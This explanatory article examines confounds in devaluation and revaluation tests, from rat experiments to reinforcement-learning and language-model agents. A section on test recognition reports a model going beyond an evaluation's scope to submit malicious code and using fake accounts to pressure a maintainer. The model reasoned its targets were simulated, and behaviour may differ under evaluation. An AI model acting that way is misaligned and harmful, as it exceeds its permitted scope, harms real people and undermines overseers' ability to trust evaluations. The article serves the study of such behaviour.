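# Confounds in interpreting devaluation and revaluation tests of artificial agents

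## What a devaluation test measures and how it is carried over to artificial agents

A devaluation test is an experiment to find out whether an agent acts for the sake of an outcome. An experimenter trains the agent to take an action that earns an outcome, makes that outcome worthless, and then observes whether the agent keeps working for it. Devaluation is one kind of revaluation, which is any change after training to an outcome's worth or to the route that leads to it. Animal psychologists developed the test on rats in the 1970s and 1980s, and others adapted it for monkeys and people. Researchers have begun to apply it to artificial agents, both programs that learn from reward and language models that act through software tools.

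An agent that stops is usually interpreted as having worked for the outcome, and one that carries on as having acted out of habit. In AI safety, a more worrying interpretation of carrying on is that the agent may have come to value the means for its own sake. The behaviour alone does not establish any of these interpretations. An agent can also stop because the test situation differs from the one it learned in, or because it has become less active in general, and it can carry on because information about the change never reached it. Processes like these are confounds, which produce or hide the result the experimenter is looking for.

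### The experiment with rats

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported the experiment that textbook accounts of the method still start from. In the first phase, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Pressing earned either sugar pellets or grain pellets, and each rat also received the other food whether or not it pressed, as Perez and Dickinson (2019) recount in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. In the second phase, the experimenters removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two foods, until they refused it. This was the food earned by pressing for the experimental group and the other food for the control group. In the third phase, the experimenters returned the lever and counted presses, which no longer produced food.

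The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. Adams and Dickinson found this twice, once with the two foods on separate days and once with them alternating within each session.

The lever had to be absent during the second phase because a rat that fell ill while pressing might learn to avoid the lever. The control group went through the same illness and also lost its taste for a food, so any general effect of sickness or passing time should have lowered its pressing just as much. The experimental rats might still have acquired a stronger aversion, but tests in which the rats could earn food again showed aversions of about equal strength in the two groups.

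The third phase is an extinction test, in which the experimenter withholds the outcome so that the agent cannot learn the outcome's new value during the test. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat would press it, get a pellet that now disgusted it, and press less from then on, as would any animal that learns from the consequences of its actions. Without pellets, the rat can rely only on what it learned earlier, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. It learned these two facts in different phases and never experienced them together, so a drop in pressing from the start of the test suggests that the rat combined them.

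An action is goal-directed if the agent chooses it because of what it expects the action to bring and what that outcome is worth now. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, split this definition into two conditions: the agent knows the link between action and outcome, and it currently desires the outcome. A habit meets neither condition. It is triggered by a situation in which it was rewarded, whatever its outcome is worth now. The evidence that an action is goal-directed rather than habitual is the devaluation effect, a drop in how much the agent performs the action after its outcome loses its worth, compared with a control whose outcome was not devalued.

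Whether the effect appears depends heavily on how the animal learned. The earliest attempts with rats all failed, and Perez and Dickinson trace the failures to the schedule of reward. Those studies used interval schedules, under which food becomes available again only after some time. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, under which every press has the same chance of producing food. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues matched the two schedules, first for the chance of food per press and then for the rate of food, and each time only the ratio-trained rats showed the effect. Kosaki and Dickinson later found the effect after interval training as well, when they trained rats with two levers that earned different foods.

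Long training is the standard way to induce habits, but it does not work reliably in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit et al., 2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits in healthy volunteers by overtraining. A devaluation result therefore describes one action with one training history, and it would be rash to treat it as a fixed trait of the animal or learning algorithm.

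### Model-based and model-free learning

Researchers who build artificial agents mostly use a different pair of terms, model-based and model-free, which come from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to act from reward. A model-based agent chooses actions by predicting their consequences with a learned model of its environment. A model-free agent chooses without such a model, using stored action values or a stored policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation).

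Suppose an agent can go left, which earns an apple, or right, which earns a berry, and each fruit is worth 1. In the notation of Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, simplified a little, a model-based agent works out the value Q of going left when it has to choose:

Q(left) = Σ T(s′ | left) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here T is the learned probability that going left leads to situation s′, R is the reward the agent expects there, V is the value of whatever comes after, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. A model-free agent keeps Q(left) in memory and adjusts it only after going left and seeing what happens:

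Q(left) ← Q(left) + η × [R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(left)]

The learning rate η sets how far each experience moves the stored value, and the "max" term is the highest stored value among the next actions a′.

If the trial ends with the fruit, the future terms vanish, and after training both agents have a Q(left) of 1. The apple is then made worthless. Once the model-based agent's R for the apple is 0, its Q(left) is 0 at the next choice. The model-free agent's stored value stays at 1 until it has further experience of going left. If the test kept delivering apples, with a learning rate η of 0.1, that value would fall to 0.9 after one apple and to about 0.35 after ten. The model-free agent would then look goal-directed within a few dozen moves, so the outcome is withheld during the test for the same reason as with the rats.

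The terms "goal-directed" and "habitual" correspond only roughly to "model-based" and "model-free". Dolan and Dayan describe this association as the basis of much later work. A habit in the older sense is a response triggered by the situation, with no estimate of value. Model-free learning, however, ranks actions by the reward they have brought, and *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* faults it for missing exactly what makes a habit independent of its outcome. In the computational model of *Habits without values*, habits grow through the direct strengthening of recently taken actions, with no need to evaluate what the actions will bring. The match between goal-directed and model-based is also imperfect, because some learners that never plan pass devaluation tests.

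Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, tested the mapping directly with 90 people recruited online. The participants played two interleaved choice games, one for gold coins and one for silver, at a cost of one cent per choice. The experimenters then announced that the container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind were worth nothing, and hid the results of all choices during the test. People whose earlier choices had shown more model-based learning were better at holding back from choices for the worthless coins (regression coefficient 0.10, p = 0.003). The signature of model-free learning had no significant relation to devaluation sensitivity (−0.003, p = 0.945). These data therefore support the link between more model-based learning and less habit, but not the link between more model-free learning and more habit.

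Gillan and colleagues also note that the test cannot show why someone keeps working for a worthless outcome. The habit may be strong, goal-directed control may be weak, or both, and the behaviour is the same in each case.

### The three phases in a machine

In the artificial version of the test, a trained policy takes the place of the trained rat. The policy's weights, the numbers in the network set by training, hold whatever the agent has learned. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) sketches a machine version of the experiment that begins with an agent trained by consequences. This means that the agent earns rewards for its responses and reads no description of the behaviour it is supposed to acquire.

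*Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (Watson, Gladwin and colleagues, 2022) points out that in a common version of the test for people, every outcome earns points during training, so a participant can do perfectly well without noticing which response earns which outcome. Likewise, as long as both fruits are worth 1, the apple-and-berry agent's reward doesn't depend on knowing that left means apple. Watson and colleagues avoided this problem by changing which outcomes were valuable from one training block to the next, and a designer could vary the worth of the fruits across training episodes in the same way.

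In the second phase, the agent must get information that the apple has lost its value. Setting the apple's reward to zero in the code is not enough, because a policy with frozen weights that receives no information about reward cannot detect the edit and will behave exactly as before, however it makes its choices. One solution is a separate learning phase in which the agent receives apples without going left and gets no reward for them, much as the rats ate their pellets with the lever gone. Another is an observation, such as a display of current prices, provided the agent learned in training what the display means. A language-model agent can be told, as people usually are. Schulz and Scheuber allow for both an unannounced change of reward in a separate phase and announcing the change.

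However the experimenter changes an outcome's value, they need to check that the subject has registered the change. Rats show that they have by refusing the pellets. Gillan and colleagues gave participants four seconds to grab coins freely from a display, reasoning that people who had understood the announcement would leave the worthless ones. The equivalent for the fruit agent is to offer it an apple and a berry directly, without requiring a left or right action.

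The third phase runs with frozen weights. This is stricter than extinction in an animal, since a rat keeps learning during the test, if only that the lever no longer delivers food. But a language model with frozen weights can still learn from the text in its context, which may include a record of its recent actions and their results. An agent with an internal memory can also carry information from one step to the next. If either observes that apples no longer bring reward, it can adjust its behavior without any change to its weights. The experimenter therefore has to hide the outcomes as well as freeze the weights.

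Unlike an animal, an artificial agent can be copied exactly before the devaluation, and the experimenter can use the copy as the control. Schulz and Scheuber call for testing the copy under the same conditions as the devalued agent and repeating the runs, because two identical agents that choose their actions partly at random will not behave identically on any one run.

### Why safety researchers want the test

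An agent that learns to reach an end by some means could be pursuing either the end or the means, and in training the two usually go together. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a maze game that separates them. The agent collects keys, each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. At test the ratio was reversed, and the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless and the detours delayed its reward.

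The training scores would not have revealed this. A later study of the same game, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), illustrates why with two kinds of level. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for themselves behaves almost the same as one that values only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys goes off to collect them, while the other does not.

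*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports a similar pattern in a game where agents gather apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Shields are useless once the monsters are gone. An agent trained on 25-step episodes and then run for longer collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced periods without monsters, behaved almost like the 200-step agent.

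*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which valuing a means as an end leads to the worst possible result. An agent moves between a common state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1, and a final state worth a large amount M, after which it returns to the common state and is stuck there for a long time. The best policy passes through the intermediate state to reach M. If the reward function wrongly assigns the intermediate state even a twentieth of M, the best policy under that function is to stay there forever, which earns a true average of −1 per step. The paper's theorem concerns faulty reward functions, and the agents in the key and shield games had correct ones. But the same calculation would apply to an agent that had itself come to value the intermediate state.

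A devaluation test can make the chests worthless and check whether the agent still collects keys. If it does, it may have come to value keys, or it may have a habit of heading for any key in view. A habit gives no reason to expect the agent to find new ways to get keys when the old route closes, but valuing keys does. Langosco and colleagues concede that objectives other than the ones they propose could explain what their agents did.

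### Total responding and preference

In the earlier example, the apple is on the agent's left and the berry is on its right. Before the test, the agent goes left in 45% of its moves, goes right in 45%, and does something else in the remaining 10%. The experimenter then devalues only the apple, which is called outcome-specific devaluation. During the test, both actions are available but the outcomes stay hidden.

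Two numbers describe what happens next. Total responding, T, is the share of behaviour that goes to the two trained actions together. Preference, S, is the part of T that goes to the action whose outcome is intact:

T = left + right

S = right / (left + right)

Here are three possible results.

| | Left (apple) | Right (berry) | Other | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
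| Pattern A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Pattern B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Pattern C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

In pattern A, the agent works as much as before but has shifted its effort to the berry. In pattern B, it does less of everything it learned and treats the worthless apple and the good berry alike. In pattern C, its behavior has not changed.

An experimenter who records only the left action sees its share fall from 0.45 to 0.10 in pattern A and from 0.45 to 0.20 in pattern B, and will report a devaluation effect both times. The left share equals T × (1 − S), so it falls if preference rises or total responding drops, and an experimenter can't tell from the left share alone which happened. Comparison with an untouched copy of the agent doesn't resolve this, because the copy's left share stays at 0.45 in either case. Recording the share of the right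 action as well, as a choice test does, helps distinguish the two. The experimenter can also run a sham devaluation, which puts an identical copy through the full procedure without changing the apple's worth. If the procedure itself caused the drop in responding in pattern B, the copy's responding will drop too.

The test can be misread in two ways. First, an agent can show an effect without goal-directed control. This happens in pattern B if the experimenter looks only at the left action, and also when a model-free agent sees its apples turn worthless during the test. Second, a goal-directed agent can show no effect. An agent that chooses by consequences will show pattern C if it never learned that the apple had lost its worth, or that going left led to the apple. It may also show no effect because it lacks skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language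 Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect an agent's limited capabilities, and runs standard capability tests before drawing any conclusion about goals.

A single line of rat experiments may contain both errors. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions, a chain pull and a lever press, in a fixed order for sugar water. They then made eight rats ill straight after a sugar session and another eight six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In an extinction test the next day, the rats made ill immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In a further experiment, every rat was made ill immediately, and half of them tasted the sugar again before the test. Those rats also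 performed the first action less. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the first action depends on the sugar's value as the rat has experienced it, so it does not decline until the rat has tasted the sugar again after the illness. They attribute the immediate drop in the second action to a Pavlovian process, a learned reaction to signals that food is near, which does not require the rat to weigh what the action will bring.

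## Changed test conditions: responding that falls because the situation looks unfamiliar

Comparing an agent's responding before and after devaluation isolates the effect of the outcome's value only if nothing else has changed, and usually something else has. A rat may have spent several sessions in a box with no lever and fallen ill there, and during the test the lever delivers nothing. An artificial agent may face repainted objects, an unusual number on a display or an extra sentence in its prompt. Any of these changes can reduce responding, regardless of the outcome's value, because the test situation differs from the one in which the agent learned. Psychologists call this effect generalization decrement.

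### How an unfamiliar input lowers responding

Training shapes a policy only for the inputs that the agent meets along the way. Suppose an agent has learned to go left for a red apple, and its policy depends on two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 when the apple in view is red and 0 when it is any other colour. The second, x₂, is 1 while rewards keep arriving and 0 when they stop. The probability of going left is

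P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the weights after training are w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = 1.0. With both inputs at 1, as they always were in training, z is 2.2 and the agent goes left in 90% of its moves. If the experimenter withholds reward, x₂ becomes 0, z falls to 1.2, and the agent goes left in 77% of its moves. If the apple is also green, z falls to 0 and the agent goes left in 50% of its moves. The formula doesn't include the apple's value, so these percentages would be the same if that value had doubled.

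One cannot tell from training performance how large the loss will be. Because both inputs were always 1, only the sum of the weights affected behaviour. Weights of 2.0 and 0.2, or of 0.2 and 2.0, would also have produced 90% left moves. But when reward stops, an agent with the first pair of weights still goes left in 88% of its moves, and an agent with the second pair in only 55%.

Corbit and Janak (2016), in *Changes in the Influence of Alcohol-Paired Stimuli on Alcohol Seeking*, describe the same uncertainty in animals. A rat that presses a lever out of habit is responding to a cue, but nobody knows exactly which one. It could be the box, the sight of the lever, the rat's own movements or the outcome itself, and it may differ between rats. If the outcome is one of the cues, an extinction test removes part of the training situation by design.

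Animals usually respond more weakly in an unfamiliar situation, but an unfamiliar input can make a neural network either less or more likely to take the trained action.

### Rats in a different box

Mark Bouton's laboratory at the University of Vermont studies the effect by training rats in one set of boxes and testing them in another, with different smells, floors and wall patterns. *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference* (Steinfeld, 2019) summarises an experiment that Eric Thrailkill and Bouton published in 2015. Some rats had moderate training in pressing a lever for food, and others had extensive training. The experimenters then paired the food with injections that caused illness for half of each group. The other half received the same food and injections separately, and so kept their taste for the food. Every rat had one extinction test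 in its training box and another in a familiar box where it had never pressed a lever.

All groups pressed less in the second box. Devaluation lowered pressing only in the moderately trained rats, and by the same amount in both boxes.

The extensively trained rats pressed less in the second box than in the first, whether they had an aversion to the food or still liked it. An experimenter who tested only the rats with the aversion could easily have mistaken this drop for an effect of the aversion.

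The group that received food and injections separately is the animal version of a sham devaluation. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* uses the term for a similar arrangement. Both groups drank the same sugar water in their home cages and received both a sickening and a harmless injection, but only one group had the sickening injection paired with the sugar water. About two days later, the paired group drank far less sugar water than before, while the sham group drank slightly more.

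A change of box may also alter what controls the behaviour. Steinfeld and Bouton tested whether it can turn a habit back into a goal-directed action. In one experiment in Steinfeld's thesis, 16 rats pressed a lever for 3 sessions in box A, few enough for the action to stay goal-directed, and then for 12 sessions in box B, enough to produce a habit in the laboratory's earlier work. The experimenters then devalued the food in both boxes for half the rats. At test, devaluation significantly reduced pressing in A (p = 0.034) but not in B (p = 0.234). Another experiment, with 48 rats, added box C, where no rat had pressed before. Devaluation significantly reduced pressing in A (p = 0.019) and C (p = 0.014), but the drop in B was again not significant (p = 0.094).

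*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) concludes that habits depend more on the context in which they formed than goal-directed actions do. If so, an experimenter who trains a habit in one context and tests it in another may find a real devaluation effect and wrongly infer that the behaviour was already goal-directed in the training context.

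The evidence for this switch is weaker than the separate p-values suggest, because a significant effect in A and a non-significant one in B do not establish that the two effects differ. The interaction directly tests whether devaluation lowered pressing more in one box than in the other. It was not close to significant in either the smaller experiment (p = 0.25) or the larger one.

In another experiment in the thesis, 16 rats trained for 12 sessions in A and then had several extinction sessions in B. In the first session in B, devaluation clearly lowered pressing (p < 0.001), although the rats had trained long enough to form a habit. By the second session the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.167), and when the rats returned to A the two groups pressed at similar rates (p = 0.748). Steinfeld suggests that the move to B weakened the habit, which then recovered, but finds the second-session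 result hard to explain.

Bouton counts time, hunger, stress, drug states and other behaviours as context, as well as the box. In one of the laboratory's experiments, rats with a well-practised habit kept pressing for devalued food. Devaluation did reduce pressing in other rats that had the same training and devaluation but ate an unrelated kind of pellet in their home cage for 30 minutes just before the test. Bouton suggests that the unexpected food acted as a change of context, or that it restored the rats' attention to what they were doing. Experimenters also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill before a test. This feeding might therefore affect the balance between habit and goal-directed control as well as the value of the food.

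### Contexts that hide the effect

A context can also remove a devaluation effect without making the animal less active. Kendig, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, gave 28 rats seven one-hour visits to each of two boxes, one with Oreos, Pringles and jelly sweets and the other with ordinary laboratory chow. By the last visits, the rats were taking in about eight times as much energy in the junk-food box as in the chow box. They then learned to press two levers in a third box, one for grain pellets and the other for sugar solution.

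For an hour before each test, the rats could eat or drink as much of one of the two rewards as they wanted. The experimenters then placed them in one of the three boxes for ten minutes, inserted both levers, and counted presses for five minutes without delivering any reward. Each rat took the test in all three boxes, in varying order. The analysis left out two rats that had strongly favoured one lever during training.

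In the training box and the chow box, the rats pressed less on the lever for the reward they had just had their fill of (p = 0.01 and p = 0.019). In the junk-food box they pressed the two levers about equally (p = 0.576). The interaction was significant (p = 0.033), so this is stronger evidence than Steinfeld's experiments gave that the effect depended on the box. In the terms used for the apple-and-berry agent, total responding (T) did not differ between the boxes, while S moved back towards 0.5 in the junk-food box.

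Unfamiliarity cannot explain this result, because the rats had never pressed a lever in the chow box either, and the devaluation effect survived there. The difference must come from what the rats had learned about each box. In a second experiment, Kendig and colleagues played a sound in the junk-food box that the rats had previously heard with chow, and the devaluation effect returned. In a further test, rats in the junk-food box were still sated on the particular food they had eaten, so they had registered its change in value even though their choice of lever in that box did not reflect it.

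The place where devaluation happens can also matter. In *A time course analysis of satiety-induced instrumental outcome devaluation*, rats ate their fill of one food and took the test later. Up to two hours afterwards, they ate less of that food and worked less for it. After five hours they still ate less of it but no longer worked less for it, unless they had eaten their fill in the same place where they worked for food. Checking that an animal refuses the devalued food is therefore not enough, because it may not apply that knowledge when it acts somewhere else.

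Garrett et al. (2023) simulated a process that could produce such failures. Their agent plans with a model of its environment but also sorts its experiences into groups, as if different rules held in different circumstances. If it assigns the devaluation to one group and its earlier training to another, it can keep working for the outcome when the training situation seems to have returned. Although the agent had no model-free component, after long training it looked habitual in a devaluation test and still refused the devalued outcome in a consumption test.

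### Changed inputs in artificial agents

The obvious way to make an object in a game worthless is to remove it or change its appearance. In the maze where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, an experimenter might remove all the chests to test whether the agent still collects keys. But training levels had more chests than keys, so the agent would have little or no experience of a maze without chests. If it collects fewer keys, its key collecting may have depended on the value of opening chests, or its network may respond poorly to an image with no chests in it.

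Repainting the chests blue allows a cleaner comparison between two copies of the trained agent. Both copies learn about blue chests in a separate phase with no keys. One learns that blue chests give no reward, and the other learns that they give as much reward as before. Both are then tested in the same maze with the same blue chests. Neither copy has collected keys with blue chests present before, so the colour alone cannot explain a difference between them.

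Some agents receive the current worth of an outcome as an input, for example as a number on a display. If the apple's number ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and the experimenter sets it to 0, the network has to extrapolate. The agent may go left less often because the apple is worthless, or because the network has never processed a 0 in that position. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter can also set the number to 2, which is equally far outside the range. If the agent goes left less often at 2 as well, it is probably reacting to the unfamiliar number. Including 0 in training for other fruits is better still, because then only the combination of 0 and apple is new at the test.

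Language-model agents usually receive the change in value as text. Adding a sentence such as "apples no longer earn points" changes the apple's stated worth, but it also lengthens the prompt, adds a mention of apples and interrupts the instructions. A sham version needs a sentence of similar length and abruptness, in the same place, that doesn't change the apple's worth. This could be "apples still earn one point" or, if the task has no pears, "pears no longer earn points". It makes sense to run both, because only the first mentions apples and only the second describes a loss of value. Replacing the whole task description is harder to control for, because the new text may directly imply the right action.

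Withholding reward can change an agent's inputs. Many agents with an internal memory receive their last action and last reward as inputs at every step, so an extinction test replaces a familiar stream of rewards with a run of zeros. The agent with weights of 0.2 and 2.0 would drop from 90% to 55% from this change alone.

Whether the zeros are merely unfamiliar depends on training. If the agent learned in tasks where the rewarded action sometimes changed, a run of zeros signals it to try something else, so it relearns during the test. The experimenter could avoid the zeros by supplying a reward of 1 after every move, but this could lead the agent to repeat whatever it did first. It is better to hide the reward input now and then during training, with a separate marker for "hidden" so that the agent does not confuse missing information with a reward of zero. The test can then use the same marker,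 which the agent has already seen.

### When a model recognises a test

A language model may also respond to signs that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as an AI system's ability to recognise when someone is testing it, and evaluation invariance as the extent to which it behaves the same whether or not it believes this. If a model lacks invariance and behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, a devaluation result from one context may not hold in the other.

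A security incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to account for such a belief. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

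Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the evaluation in simulation for AISI. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

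Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An attack by a model that believed its target was simulated would therefore still count, although one would discount a rat's slower pressing in a strange box. Their findings also affect how devaluation tests should be designed. If what a model says about its situation does not reliably predict how it acts, then sorting runs by whether the model says it is in a test, and comparing devaluation effects between the groups, will not separate test from non-test contexts. The experimenter has to vary the signs of a test directly and assign them to runs at random.

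Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the cause was better training or awareness of the evaluation. Both may have changed between models, so comparing the models' behaviour cannot show which one caused the improvement.

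Knowing how often a model recognises tests does not show how that recognition changes its behaviour. cheema cites Anthropic's figures for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its automated audit transcripts, a judge found that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32%, 35% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour.

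In a devaluation test, a model that suspects an experiment might abandon the worthless outcome because it guesses that the experimenter wants it to adapt, or it might keep pursuing that outcome because it takes the announcement for a distraction to ignore. The announcement may itself reveal the test, since people seldom interrupt a task to say that apples are worthless. A sham announcement controls for this only if it looks equally contrived, and the experimenter should check that the model recognises a test about equally often after either message.

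### Separating value from context

To measure how much of a drop in responding comes from the outcome's loss of value and how much from the changed situation, the experimenter varies the two independently. Suppose the experimenter makes four copies of an agent with a single trained action, which earns an apple. Two copies go through a phase in which apples stop being rewarding. The other two go through a sham phase with the same number of apples and the same amount of learning, but apples stay rewarding. One copy from each pair is then tested in the training context, and the other in a new context, for example one with different walls. The experimenter hides reward from all four copies in a way the agent encountered during training. The numbers below are the share of moves each copy spends on the trained action.

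| | Training context | Test context |
|---|---|---|
| Sham devaluation | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Devaluation | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The agent's normal responding is 0.90. In the new context, it falls to 0.55 in the sham copy, whose apple has kept its value, and to 0.25 in the devalued copy. The change of context therefore accounts for 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 of the devalued copy's drop, and the apple's loss of value accounts for the remaining 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30. An experimenter without the sham copies might compare only 0.90 with 0.25 and attribute the whole drop of 0.65 to devaluation.

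If the agent were purely habitual, the devalued copies would match the sham copies, with 0.90 in the training context and 0.55 in the new one. The naive comparison would still give an apparent effect of 0.35, due entirely to context.

The split into 0.35 and 0.30 applies only to the new context. In the training context, devaluation lowers responding from 0.90 to 0.30, a fall of 0.60, which is twice the fall it causes in the new context. Changing the context after devaluation lowers responding by only another 0.05, for the same total of 0.65. The effects of value and context are therefore not additive, and their interaction is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. Part of the reason may be that the copies in the new context have less responding left to lose. But devaluation also removes a smaller proportion of responding there, about 55% compared with 67%. An experimenter who tested only in the new context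 would find a real effect but underestimate how strongly the agent's usual behaviour depends on the apple.

If the news about the apple comes through a prompt or a display, that news is an input, so no devalued copy can be tested with exactly its training inputs. All four copies then need a message, true for one pair and sham for the other, and the two contexts differ in all the other inputs.

The interaction also needs more data than the simple effect. Suppose each run yields a single yes-or-no choice and each copy makes 25 independent runs. The effect of devaluation in the new context, 0.30, is about 2.3 times its standard error, which is enough for the usual significance test. The interaction is also 0.30, but it combines the noise of all four copies, so it is only about 1.7 times its standard error. With 100 runs per copy, that rises to 3.5. Extra runs of a trained network usually cost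 little, whereas rats are expensive, and Steinfeld's analysis of the smaller experiment included 15.

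## General decline in motivation or ability, and the choice test that detects it

Devaluation can also change the agent itself. A rat that has just eaten its fill of sugar pellets is less hungry, so it may work less for any food. A network retrained to treat apples as worthless may have become worse at reaching any fruit. Either way, the agent takes the action that produced the devalued outcome less often, even if it never acted for the sake of that outcome.

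A sham devaluation can detect harm done by the procedure itself, but not a general decline caused by the loss of worth, because the apple keeps its worth for the sham copy. Detecting that kind of decline requires a second action whose outcome keeps its worth.

### Satiety in rats

In *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, Lingawi, Berman and colleagues (2022) studied how signals for food affect lever pressing, and also measured how much a full stomach reduces pressing. In their first experiment, 24 rats learned that a sound signalled one kind of pellet and, separately, that pressing a lever earned a second kind. Before the test, eight rats had free access to the signalled pellets for an hour, eight had the same access to a third kind not used in training, and eight got no meal.

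Pressing the lever had never earned either of the foods in these meals. Yet both sated groups pressed far less than the hungry group in the extinction test (p < 0.001), and the two sated groups did not differ. If pressing had earned one of those foods, the same drop could have been mistaken for a devaluation effect. Some of the decline may have spread from one kind of pellet to another because they were similar. But the rats could tell the pellets apart, since in a later consumption test they ate more of a pellet they had not just eaten their fill of.

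Two further experiments each used 16 rats and two levers, one for grain pellets and one for sugar water. To keep the rats pressing after the meal, Lingawi and colleagues used a method that had worked in earlier taste aversion studies. For three days both levers earned a third outcome, a carbohydrate solution called polycose, and then for one last day they earned the original outcomes again. The polycose was never devalued, so the levers should have remained worth pressing.

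The precaution had no apparent effect. Pressing fell steeply whether the rats had filled up on both original foods or only one (p < 0.001 in each case). The fall after they had eaten both foods is hard to interpret, because a rat that worked only for those two outcomes would also have stopped pressing both levers. In the experiment where they filled up on one food, most of the fall was on the lever that earned that food, which a general loss of appetite cannot explain.

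Devaluing a food through illness seems to cause less general decline. Lingawi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Holland in which taste aversion changed the rats' baseline pressing little or not at all.

### Idleness, damage and refusals in artificial agents

An artificial agent may become idle because its environment has less to offer. Suppose it costs an agent 0.6 to enter an orchard, where it will find either an apple or a berry with equal probability. Each fruit is worth 1, and ending the episode at the gate is worth 0. Entering has an expected return of

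0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

so the agent enters. Once the apple is worthless, the expected return is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.6 = −0.1

and the agent does better to end the episode at once. It stops collecting berries as well as apples. This is correct planning, but it looks like pattern B from the earlier table, in which the agent does less of everything it learned.

A milder form of general decline in motivation affects speed. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) treats the average rate of reward as the amount an agent loses per second of waiting, so an agent that receives less reward loses less by being slow. An agent built on this principle could slow down in all its actions after one of its outcomes is devalued.

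Retraining can impair skills that have nothing to do with apples, because the weights that represent the apple's worth may also help the network recognise walls or choose a path. Small losses of skill compound over a long task. Suppose reaching any fruit takes ten correct moves in a row. If the agent makes each move correctly with probability 0.99, it succeeds in 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of its attempts. If retraining lowers that probability to 0.90, it succeeds in only about 35%. An experimenter who counts apples would see a large drop and might conclude that the agent had lost interest in them.

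A language-model agent may refuse the whole task. This is especially likely if the experimenter devalues the apples by calling them poisoned, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Suppose the model fetches the apple in 45 of 100 runs before the announcement. Afterwards, it refuses in 60 runs, fetches the apple in 20 and fetches the berry in 20. If the experimenter counts refusals as runs without an apple, the drop from 45 to 20 looks like a devaluation effect, although the model shows no preference for the berry.

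Discarding the refusals can also mislead, because a model that sets out for the apple and then refuses to pick it up may be responding to the change the experimenter wanted to test. It is better to record refusals separately, note when in the run each one occurs, and announce the devaluation in neutral words such as "apples no longer earn points".

### Two actions and two outcomes

The standard control is outcome-specific devaluation, in which two actions earn different outcomes and only one outcome is devalued. A general decline in motivation or ability should reduce both actions. To reduce only the action that earned the devalued outcome, the agent needs some information about which action earns which outcome. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, explain that two levers are used to control for the general effects of devaluation and extinction on motivation.

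In 1985, Colwill and Rescorla reported experiments with two responses and two outcomes. Later researchers often devalued one of the outcomes by satiety instead of illness, as Kendig and colleagues did in their junk-food experiment.

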